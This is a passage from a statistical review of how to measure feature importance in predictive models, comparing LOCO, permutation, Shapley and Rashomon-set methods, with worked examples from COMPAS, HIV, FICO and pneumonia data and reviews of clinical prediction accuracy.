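Williamson and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated datasets at each of several sizes, from 100 to 4,000 cases. They used a probit regression, a model that adds up smooth curves, a random forest, and a weighted combination of several model types called the Super Learner. When they scored the models on cases set aside from training, the intervals for all four learners approached the intended 95% coverage as the samples grew. When they scored the models on their own training cases, the intervals for the random forest and the Super Learner fell short of that coverage. The test was easy because it had only two features, which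 were independent, and the Super Learner's component models included the exact formula that generated the data.

### Which measure answers which question

A doctor with a panel of biomarkers might want to know which are associated with a disease, whether she can drop one test without losing accuracy, or whether a few cheap tests can replace an expensive one. Ewald and colleagues show that these are different questions about association, and that no score can be used to answer more than one of them.

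| Question about the feature | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Does it help to predict the outcome by itself? | A model trained on this feature alone against a constant prediction |
| Does it help when all the other features are known? | LOCO, or shuffling the feature only among cases with similar values of the others |
| Does it help when a chosen group of features is known? | A model trained on the group with the feature against one trained on the group without it |

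Ordinary permutation importance is a poor guide to all three. It indicates an association with the outcome only if the feature is independent of the other features among cases with the same outcome, which is rarely realistic.

For the model-training comparisons, a score above zero implies an association if the models are the best possible ones. A score of zero does not necessarily rule one out. Suppose $x_2$ sets the outcome's average and $x_1$ sets its spread around that average. The best predictor under squared error uses only $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets a score of zero despite its association with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues prove that zero does imply no association for each question in the table when the analyst uses the best possible predictor under cross-entropy loss, which scores the whole predicted distribution.

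They also compared the measures on 10,000 simulated cases. The features $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ were independent, $x_2$ was a near copy of $x_1$, and $x_4$ was a near copy of $x_3$. The outcome was $x_4 + x_5 + x_4x_5$ plus a little noise. A linear regression with product terms and a random forest both reached an $R^2$ above 0.99. For both models, training on one feature at a time identified $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ as important, while LOCO identified only $x_5$. Permutation importance depended on the model. In the linear regression, it assigned importance to the irrelevant $x_1$ and $x_2$ because the formula contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which almost cancels out in unpermuted cases.

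Both $x_4$ and $x_5$ are associated with the outcome once the other features are known, although Ewald and colleagues say that only $x_5$ is. Leaving out $x_4$ would triple the best predictor's mean squared error, from 0.01 to 0.03, while leaving out $x_5$ would raise it by about 2. $x_4$ is therefore about 1% as important as $x_5$, which is hard to see on a chart scaled to the largest score.

*Null importance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for scores of zero. A LOCO score of zero means that the best achievable error is no worse without the feature, while zero importance in a partial dependence plot means that the average prediction does not change as the feature changes. A feature can have zero importance in one sense but not the other.

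### Two predictors that carry the same information

The most common objection to LOCO concerns correlated features. Suppose $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}$, where both predictors are normally distributed with variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Together they explain a variance of $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.95 = 3.9$. Without $X_2$, the best predictor of $Y$ is $1.95X_1$, because the best estimate of $X_2$ from $X_1$ is $0.95X_1$. This predictor explains a variance of $1.95^2 = 3.8025$, so withholding $X_2$ loses only 0.0975, or 2.5% of the explained variance. Withholding $X_1$ instead loses the same amount. A reader who took these numbers as shares of the total would conclude that neither feature matters much, although together they account for all the predictable variance.

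*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) gives the example of two perfectly correlated features in a study of which patients benefit most from a treatment. Both features can have importance scores of exactly zero even if they predict the benefit very well.

Defenders of the definition can reply that 0.0975 is the right answer to the question of whether a hospital could stop measuring $X_1$. It could, as long as it kept measuring $X_2$. Other questions need other calculations:

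| Calculation | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Lose $X_1$ but keep $X_2$ | 0.0975 |
| Use $X_1$ alone instead of no features | 3.8025 |
| Average the two results above (Shapley value) | 1.95 |
| Treat $X_1$ and $X_2$ as if they were independent | 1 |
| Lose both features | 3.9 |

Williamson and colleagues recommend using scientific knowledge either to group features that are likely to be highly correlated or to build a causal model. They used data on 611 HIV viruses to study which parts of a viral protein predict whether the antibody VRC01 can neutralise the virus. They defined 13 groups among about 800 individual features and measured how much adding each group improved predictions that otherwise used only the infected person's geographic region. The sites where the virus binds to the CD4 receptor on human cells were among the five most important groups for both accuracy and AUC, which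 agrees with laboratory experiments. However, the size of the scores and the p-values depended greatly on which measure they used.

The Shapley value avoids giving duplicate features scores of zero by dividing the credit between them. But Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, conclude that Shapley values are much more complicated than LOCO, take much more computation, and offer little beyond it. In the example above, the value of 1.95 is hard to interpret because it averages 0.0975, where $X_1$ is nearly useless, and 3.8025, where it is nearly sufficient. Reporting the two numbers separately would show that the two features can replace each other.

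Verdinelli and Wasserman also discuss measures that remove the effect of correlation. Here, these measures give 1 for each feature, matching the equal slopes in the formula. But they average over combinations of $X_1$ and $X_2$ that almost never occur, and outside a simple linear model, the data may contain little information about the outcome for those combinations.

### Shuffling and impossible cases

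Permutation importance has the same problem, because shuffling one feature creates combinations that were not in the training data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status produces records of pregnant men, and the feature's score then depends partly on the model's arbitrary predictions for them.

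Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features, including the first two, had a weight of 1, and the other weights ranged from 0 to 1.5. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the same order for a linear model, a random forest and a neural network. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the linear model's ranking stayed the same, but the random forest and the neural network ranked those two above the three other features with a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

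A smaller example shows how this happens in a random forest. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ is closely correlated with it, so nearly all training cases have either two high values or two low ones. Shuffling $x_2$ can give a case with two high values a low $x_2$ instead. The true outcome would stay high, but some trees group the altered case with training cases that have two low values, and so predict a low outcome. The forest's error rises, and $x_2$ appears important. Neural networks failed in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data, and the networks' predictions varied much more in regions without training cases, which also inflated the importance scores.

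The error can be very large on real data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, trained a linear regression with product terms to predict house prices, in thousands of dollars, in 506 areas of Boston. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was only 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled data than a constant guess of the mean price would have. When they allowed only plausible combinations of feature values, the increase fell to 0.72. SHAP values had the same problem. One area had a price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0, but the tax rate alone received a SHAP value of 448. This happened because the calculation used predictions as low as −1,000.

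To keep the combinations plausible, Borgonovo and colleagues first transform each feature to follow a normal distribution. They then predict the feature being scored from the others, shuffle only the part that the prediction misses, and convert the result back to the original scale. They prove that the altered cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the features is a Gaussian copula. For a perfect predictor and squared error, the resulting score is exactly twice the increase in loss from withholding the feature, so it ranks features in the same order as LOCO.

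In the ten-feature simulation, the true score of each correlated feature under restricted shuffling falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. With ordinary shuffling, the linear model and the neural network still gave scores close to 0.1667, and the random forest gave higher ones. With restricted shuffling, the linear model and the neural network came close to 0.0332, while the random forest's results varied more. The forest also predicted less accurately, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 against 0.99. Part of the apparent disagreement between model classes therefore came from differences in how they extrapolate.

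On the Boston data, restricted shuffling brought the linear regression's importances closer to the neural network's, and the tax rate and access to highways now ranked highest in both. In the random forest, the share of low-status residents and the number of rooms still ranked highest. On the population view, the remaining difference would be due to estimation error, since the $R^2$ of the three models ranged from 0.80 to 0.92, so they can't all have been close to the best possible predictor.

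Hooker and Mentch recommend restricting the shuffling of a feature's values or retraining the model without that feature. Four versions of these remedies ranked the simulated features in the same order for all three model classes, apart from random variation. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important for random forests under the standard method but quite unimportant after retraining without it.

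*Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) objects to retraining because it is slow and compares two entirely different models. The second objection matters less on the population view, because the two models are used only to estimate the best achievable accuracy with and without the feature.

### Small samples and features of no importance

Different learners are guaranteed to agree only in large samples, and the required sample can be very large when there are many features. According to a classical result in statistics, the best guaranteed error for a function of $d$ features with $s$ bounded derivatives shrinks as $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. This is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only if $s$ is greater than $d/2$, so with 20 features the true function would need more than ten derivatives. Real relationships are often simpler than this worst case, for example when most features don't interact,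 and some learners' errors then shrink faster. But an analyst can't confirm from the data alone that her learner's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

Williamson and colleagues found that in small samples, adding many irrelevant features biased the scores of the relevant ones and made the intervals miss the true value more often. Both problems faded as the samples grew. To avoid relying on a single learner, they combine many model types and use cross-validation to set the weights. Ewald and colleagues understand this choice but doubt that anyone can be sure they have built the best possible predictor. They also worry about basing scientific conclusions on the most complex models available.

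Features with no importance cause a separate statistical problem. If a feature is irrelevant, the best predictors with and without it are identical, so the estimated difference and its standard error both shrink towards zero. The usual test then no longer has a known error rate. Williamson and colleagues solve this by estimating the full model's accuracy on one half of the data and the reduced model's on the other, so each estimate has its own sampling noise.

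Using separate halves makes the estimate much less precise. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, suppose the full model is right 80% of the time and the reduced model 76%. Separate halves increase the standard error of the difference from about 0.009 to about 0.026, so the estimate of 0.04 is only 1.5 standard errors above zero. That is not enough to conclude that the feature matters.

Much of the work since 2025 has tried to avoid this loss. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) reports that splitting the data makes real effects substantially harder to detect, and develops a test that is valid in samples of any size. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) uses randomisation tests, which replace the feature with random draws and check whether the real values predict better. These tests don't require splitting the data or adding noise, but a standard test of this kind requires the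 distribution from which to draw the replacements. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) adapts one of Williamson and colleagues' theorems to select many features at once while limiting the expected share that are irrelevant.

Another advantage of restricted shuffling, according to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), is that it can identify an irrelevant feature in large samples if either the model of the outcome or the model of the feature given the others is accurate. According to the paper, no fully valid test is known for ordinary permutation importance, although software reports that score far more often.

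## The view that importance belongs to the whole set of good models

The population view defines importance through a single best predictor, which analysts can only approximate. Several quite different models often come close to the lowest error anyone has reached, and the data give little reason to prefer one of them. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Two analysts with the same data could therefore easily choose different models and report different importances.

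Some researchers therefore calculate a feature's importance to every model whose error is close enough to the best, and report the range. If even the lowest value is high, nobody can predict well without the feature. An analyst can drop the feature without losing much accuracy if the highest value is low, whichever model she chooses later.

### Model reliance and model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues define the set, often called the Rashomon set, by choosing a model class $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a margin $\epsilon$. With $e(f)$ for the expected error of model $f$, the set is

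$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : e(f) \le e(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}.$$

A model's *model reliance* on a feature is the model's error after shuffling the feature, divided by its ordinary error. *Model class reliance* is the interval from the lowest model reliance in the set of good models to the highest.

Consider again the outcome $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}$, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Let the noise also have variance 1. Three linear models then predict about equally well:

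| Model | Mean squared error | Reliance on $X_1$ | Reliance on $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 + X_2$ | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| $1.95X_1$ | 1.0975 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| $1.95X_2$ | 1.0975 | 1.0 | 7.9 |

Shuffling $X_1$ makes the second model's predictions unrelated to the outcome. The model's error becomes the variance of the outcome, 4.9, plus the variance of the predictions, 3.8. Dividing this sum by the model's original error, 1.0975, gives a reliance of 7.9. The third model doesn't use $X_1$, so its error stays the same and its reliance is 1. If a model counts as good when its error is within 10% of the best error, all three models are good, and their reliance on $X_1$ ranges from 1.0 to 7.9. Among all linear models within that margin, the highest reliance is 8.1, for the model $2X_1$.

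The lower end of this range follows from the LOCO score of $X_1$, 0.0975, which is just inside the margin of 0.1. The upper end shows that an analyst could also choose a good model whose error would rise eightfold if $X_1$ became uninformative.

The range doesn't depend on the algorithm an analyst uses to choose a model from the class. However, finding it means searching infinitely many models for the lowest and highest importance. Fisher and colleagues worked out how to do this for linear models and for kernel regressions, which predict from a case's similarity to a list of reference cases. They left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

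### Race, sex and criminal record in the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Using the scores and criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, the news organisation ProPublica found a linear model of the scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS must depend on race or on stand-ins for it. Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, object that the conclusion doesn't follow from one model, because another might reproduce the scores equally well without using race.

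Fisher and colleagues examined the question with 3,373 of these defendants, all recorded as African-American or Caucasian. The outcome was the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the person reoffended. They fitted a kernel regression to 500 defendants and set the margin at 10% of its cross-validated error. They then used the other 2,873 defendants to measure reliance, shuffling the features in two groups.

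| Features shuffled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good models ignore race and sex, which supports the objection to ProPublica's reasoning. But in other good models, shuffling race and sex raises the error by as much as 56%, so the result doesn't show that COMPAS ignores them. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role and matter less than the other three features. The importance ranges for the two groups of features don't overlap, although the 95% intervals around them do slightly.

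Nobody outside the company can inspect the COMPAS formula, so applying these numbers to it requires assuming that at least one good model in the class relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded stand-ins for them. The upper limit of 3.61 is also the highest value that any model in the class can have, good or bad, so COMPAS may rely on age and criminal record more than that. Low reliance on race doesn't establish that the score is fair because, as Fisher and colleagues add, prior convictions can act as a stand-in for race where arrest rates differ between racial groups.

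### Clouds, complete lists and partial orders

Separate ranges don't show how the importance of one feature depends on that of another. In the example with three models, reliance on each feature can be as low as 1.0 because a good model can ignore either one. No good model can ignore both, because its error would be 4.9. Dong and Rudin therefore treat each good model's full list of reliances as a point in space. They call the set of points a *variable importance cloud* and plot it for two features at a time. The three models give the points (3.0, 3.0), (7.9, 1.0) and (1.0, 7.9), which slope downwards because the features can replace each other.

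Dong and Rudin applied this to 7,214 Broward County defendants, predicting whether each person reoffended within two years, not their COMPAS score. All six features were yes-or-no variables, such as whether the defendant was under 20 or had any prior offence. Among good logistic regressions, reliance on prior offences reached about 1.13, compared with about 1.05 for age and for race. For each of the four features they plotted, at least one good model didn't use it, but such models were rare for prior offences.

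Models in the cloud that relied less on prior offences had to rely more on race to stay equally accurate. In the models that relied most on race, reliance on prior offences had fallen but not disappeared, and was still between 1.025 and 1.075. Dong and Rudin's summary, that race tends to matter only when prior offences don't, is therefore stronger than their numbers support.

They approximated the set of good logistic regressions by sampling coefficients around the best model. For trees, they started from the best one and reversed its predictions for one group of defendants at a time, beginning with the reversals that reduced accuracy least. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin and colleagues, 2022) made it possible to list and store every good tree of limited size. With a complete list, an analyst can find a feature's lowest and highest importance and count how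 many good trees use it.

A complete list of good models can be extremely long. In *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) study models made of unordered if-then rules, for which a complete list is even harder to compute than for trees. They developed algorithms that draw a nearly uniform sample of the good models and estimate how many there are, and they explored sets of up to 100 million models.

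Laberge and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, take the opposite approach and keep only the statements on which all the good models agree. If feature A outranks feature B in every good model, the ranking places A above B. If the models disagree, the ranking leaves the two features unordered, which makes it a partial order.

Another dataset from Dong and Rudin shows how this works. They predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop, and computed these ranges over good logistic regressions:

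| Feature | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Never drinks coffee | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Has no urgent place to go | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Coffee shop is on the way | 1.03 | 1.07 |

"Never drinking coffee" outranks "having no urgent place to go" in every good model, because its lowest importance value is above the other's highest. The second and third features' ranges overlap, but that doesn't prove any two models rank them differently. The models that rely little on the second feature might rely even less on the third, in which case the second would always rank higher. To find out, an analyst has to compare the two features within each model, which the ranges alone don't allow.

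In the three-model example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would remain unordered. This avoids a ranking that depends on the choice of model, but it omits the fact, shown by the cloud, that the two features can replace each other.

### Resampling the data

The set of good models also depends on the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a simulated dataset of 124 cases 500 times and listed all the good trees each time. The number of good trees ranged from ten to over ten thousand. They measured importance as a difference in error, so zero means no importance. In one resample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that a good model could do without it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model needs it.

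Their remedy is to average over resamples. They draw $B$ new samples from the data, find the set of good models $\mathcal{R}_b$ for each, and calculate the share of those models in which the importance of feature $j$, written $\phi_j$, is at most $k$. The average share is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}.$$

Computing this for every $k$ gives a full distribution of importance instead of two end points. Suppose one resample has two good trees, one of which uses a gene, and another has ten good trees, nine of which use it. The shares of good trees that use the gene are 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7. Pooling all twelve trees would give 0.83, because the resample with more trees would count for more.

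Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems where they knew which features determined the outcome. The new method and four existing ones, including importance clouds and permutation importance in random forests, separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. A harder test checked whether an interval computed from one dataset would contain the feature's importance to the true formula on 500 new datasets. The new method's intervals did so 95% of the time. For each of the other methods, the interval for at least one feature almost never contained the true value.

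They also drew 50 independent datasets from each problem and measured how much the intervals from different datasets overlapped, with 1 meaning identical intervals. On the problems with noise, the median overlap was 0.69 for the new method and below 0.55 for both model class reliance and importance clouds. The new method's intervals were therefore more repeatable, but still far from identical.

The method's main application was a search for genes associated with high HIV activity in infected human cells. Donnelly and colleagues used 14,614 cells from two donors and the 100 measurements that individually best predicted activity. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4% of the distribution. They found no earlier work connecting it with HIV. Three other highly ranked genes already had known links to the virus, which gives the list some credibility.

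Donnelly and colleagues describe this as strong evidence that good models need LINC00486, but their other figures support a weaker conclusion. In 96.2% of the resamples, the gene's importance range included zero, so it was common among good trees but seldom indispensable. This weaker evidence may be enough for choosing which gene to study next, since they report that such experiments cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor.

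Counting models also makes importance depend on the list of features. Suppose ten trees are good, five of which use income and five of which use age instead, so each feature matters in half of them. If the analyst adds an exact copy of income, five more good trees appear that use the copy. Age now matters in only a third of the good trees, although none of the predictions has changed. The range of reliance on age across the good trees would stay the same.

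### Features that nobody recorded

All these methods compare models built from the recorded features, so a feature can look important just because the dataset lacks a better one. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with loan records from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. When the only feature was the share of a borrower's accounts with an outstanding balance, every good model relied on it. Once the models could use other recorded features, the interval for its importance included zero. The same could happen to any feature if the analyst later obtained a missing one, such as income.

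Their method, UNIVERSE, aims to measure a feature's importance in the true relationship between the outcome and all the relevant features, including any missing from the data. Suppose income is missing and takes only two values, high and low. The true relationship then consists of two functions of the recorded features, one for each income group. Each function may predict poorly for the other group and so have a higher error on the mixed data than the best available model. But if the analyst can choose an error limit that neither function exceeds, the set of all models within that limit must contain both, even though nobody knows who belongs to which income group.

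Donnelly and colleagues write the resulting interval as

$$\Bigl[\min_f \hat\Phi_j(f) - \tau_j - \alpha,\ \ \max_f \hat\Phi_j(f) + \tau_j + \alpha\Bigr],$$

where $\hat\Phi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ to model $f$ in the sample. The minimum and maximum run over all models below the chosen error, which the method first raises to allow for the limited sample and for the penalty that tree-listing algorithms put on large trees. The term $\alpha$ allows for sampling error in the importance itself. The term $\tau_j$ allows for the possibility that the feature is distributed differently in the hidden groups.

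They tested the interval on four real datasets, including COMPAS, after replacing the outcomes with the predictions of two known trees. Each tree applied to half of the cases, and the data given to the method didn't indicate which tree applied to each case. Samples ranged from 100 to 500,000 cases. The intervals contained the true importance more often than the 80% target on all four datasets, and fell short of the target when any correction was missing. However, the test used the true values of the error threshold and of $\tau_j$, which an analyst with real data has to guess.

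The FICO data show how much depends on that guess. The most predictive feature is a risk estimate that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best small tree was 71% accurate, and all the trees with similar accuracy relied on this estimate. When Donnelly and colleagues lowered the required accuracy to 68%, with $\tau_j$ set to zero, the set included a model that didn't use the estimate. They conclude that other features could easily replace it. Their calculation doesn't identify such features or show that they exist, so it shows only that the data can't rule this out.

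### The model class, the margin and wide ranges

Researchers who report a range of importances have usually computed it within one model class, so it can omit good models of other kinds. In Dong and Rudin's results, age outranked gender in the logistic regressions, but the order reversed in the trees. Part of this difference may come from the error measure, because they used logistic loss for the regressions and the share of wrong predictions for the trees. Fisher and colleagues point out that the definition allows a mixed class, such as all linear models together with all small trees. But a mixed class is useful only if someone can search all of it, and the published algorithms cover few classes.

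Fisher and colleagues reply that the class only has to contain one good model that relies on the feature as much as the true relationship does, even if the true relationship is outside the class. They tested how far this holds by simulating the outcome $x_1 + 2x_2 - \gamma(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ plus noise and searching only linear models. A larger $\gamma$ adds more curvature, which no linear model can fit.

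Their intervals contained the true reliance at least as often as intended up to $\gamma = 0.3$, by which point ordinary bootstrap intervals around a single model had begun to fail. At 0.4 and above, both failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse. The added protection also made the intervals two to four times as wide. Advocates of sparse trees also reply that small trees often lose little accuracy on tabular data. Donnelly and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse trees performed about as well as boosted trees on the FICO data.

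The margin is harder to defend, because researchers choose it by hand and conclusions can change with it. In the three-model example, a margin of 5% instead of 10% excludes both models with a single feature. Among all linear models within the 5% margin, reliance on $X_1$ runs from about 1.2 to 6.4, so every good model now relies on $X_1$. Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate their method with rule sets for the COMPAS data and describe their accuracies, which run from 0.56 to 0.65, as similar. Few people choosing a model for use in court would treat accuracies of 0.56 and 0.65 as equally good.

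More data don't solve this problem. With unlimited cases, an analyst would know that $X_1 + X_2$ is the best predictor and that the other two models are worse, but a fixed margin of 10% would still give a range from 1.0 to 8.1. The range would then reflect how much error she is willing to tolerate, rather than uncertainty about the population. Such a range is useful to a hospital that wants to avoid an expensive test, but a biologist who wants to know how the outcome arises would learn more from the best predictor.

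Fisher and colleagues offer a version for the second purpose. If the margin covers only sampling error, it shrinks as the sample grows, and the range becomes a confidence interval for the reliance of the best model in the class. Their proof makes very few assumptions, but they admit that the intervals are too wide to be practical. For a margin that represents tolerated error or missing features, the best reply is to show the results for many margins. Fisher and colleagues and the 2025 paper on missing features both plot the range against the error allowed, so readers can see where a conclusion stops holding. In the FICO data, it stopped holding at three percentage points of accuracy below the best tree.

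Wide ranges are most common when features are strongly correlated. Fisher and colleagues regard these ranges as correct, since good models can rely on either of two correlated features. They also define a conditional version of model reliance, which measures only the information that $X_1$ adds to $X_2$ by shuffling $X_1$ among cases with the same value of $X_2$. In the three-model example, the range for $X_1$ is 1.0 to 7.9 with the original version and 1.0 to 1.35 with the conditional one. But exact matches are rare when features are continuous, so the conditional range usually also depends on a second model that predicts $X_1$ from the other features.

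## The view that simple models and simple statistics should come first

When many models predict about equally well, an analyst can choose one that people can read. Researchers who favour this approach start with a short list of rules, a regression or a correlation, and move to a complex model only if it predicts clearly better. They disagree about which simple tool to trust: some want readable models instead of complex ones with explanations attached, while others prefer statistics that need no fitted model.

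### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for readable models. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The imitation can't be perfect, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't be sure which cases those are.

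A model built to explain another model may closely imitate its predictions and still use different features. Rudin's example is ProPublica's linear model of the COMPAS scores, which depended on race, although COMPAS itself may not. She would call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

Rudin's first argument applies best to methods such as LIME, which fit a substitute model. An exact SHAP value doesn't rely on a substitute, and it can be correct even when the model is very complex. But her proposed name still suits it, since it reduces the model's behaviour to one number per feature and leaves out how the features combine.

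Her main example of an alternative is a model of rearrest within two years, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from the Broward County records:

1. Predict arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. Otherwise, predict arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

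The algorithm looks for the list that minimises training error plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. According to Rudin, the list has similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The comparison favours the list somewhat, because its rules come from the same county's data, whereas experts designed COMPAS from surveys and their own knowledge.

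Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity, at least for tables with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. She admits that readable models can be hard to build, because finding the best short list of rules is a difficult computing problem and many organisations have no analysts with the right training.

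Rudin expects accurate simple models to exist in many fields because of the Rashomon effect. If the data allow a large and varied set of good models, the set probably includes a simple one. But this variety also limits what a reader can learn from the simple model, because many equally good rule lists may use different features. She accepts that a small change to the data or the algorithm could produce a completely different model. The list above shows a defendant exactly how the model reached its prediction, but it doesn't establish that age and prior offences matter more than the features it leaves out.

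### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A well-known medical case shows what people can discover by reading a model. In the mid-1990s, an American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which learned readable rules, had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

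*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the link between asthma and a lower risk of death was real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home, where their risk would have been much higher. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they didn't know what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix this by changing one coefficient.

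Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve, and added terms for ten pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death. A doctor can look at each curve $f_j$ as a graph and each pair term $f_{jk}$ as a heat map. The readable models were also the most accurate, although the differences were small:

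| Model | AUC on 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pair terms | 0.858 |

The new model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, which a single importance score would have hidden. That shape led them to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120. Apparently, the hospitals had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

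The asthma term accurately reflected both the model and the data, since patients with asthma did die less often under the care they received. It was wrong only as a prediction of what would happen without that care. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

The case is weaker evidence about model classes. Rules, logistic regression and the additive model all learned the same pattern, so the choice among them didn't create it. Their advantage was letting a doctor see the sign of the asthma term and recognise it as implausible. Signed SHAP values for a complex model might also have shown the sign, but a ranking by average size would not, because it omits the sign.

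### Accuracy on clinical tables

If complex models usually predicted much better than simple ones, hospitals would have to weigh readability against the quality of patients' care. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 clinical studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. They extracted 282 comparisons and checked each for five possible sources of bias, such as flawed validation or giving the two methods different predictors. They measured the difference in $\ln(\text{AUC}/(1-\text{AUC}))$ between the two methods, where a positive difference favours machine learning.

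| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| High | 137 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, the interval for the fairer comparisons puts the AUC for machine learning between 0.77 and 0.83, and the average of 0.34 in the other comparisons puts it at 0.85. Much of the apparent advantage of machine learning therefore came from comparisons with possible flaws, though the interval for the fairer ones is wide enough to include a useful gain.

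The average also covers very different methods. Single decision trees, which are easy to read, did worse than the other machine learning methods and lowered the average. Most of the studies were small, with a median of 1,250 patients, and 22 of the 26 that used neural networks had only one hidden layer. Logistic regression wasn't always used as well as it could have been either, since only seven studies checked whether its predictors had curved effects. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded images and other data with very many measurements, so their result doesn't apply to those.

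More recent reviews of particular conditions also found that regression models did about as well as more complex ones. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients won't benefit when doctors reopen a blocked artery. The regression models had an average AUC of 0.83, with a range of 0.78 to 0.87. The machine learning models averaged 0.81 but varied more, from 0.65 to 0.98. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* covers models for patients who had had a heart attack. On a measure similar to the AUC, logistic regression scored 0.80 on validation data and more complex models scored 0.76.

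*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu et al., 2025) argues that researchers should stop asking which method is better overall. The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model can have a high AUC and still overstate everyone's risk. In the 2019 review, 79% of the studies didn't report whether predicted risks matched the observed ones. The review also didn't investigate whether factors such as sample size or the number of predictors explained why the differences between the methods varied. Hu and colleagues think that clinical tables tend to suit logistic regression because they are often small and noisy and have few predictors. They also think that better data would improve predictions more than complex models would.

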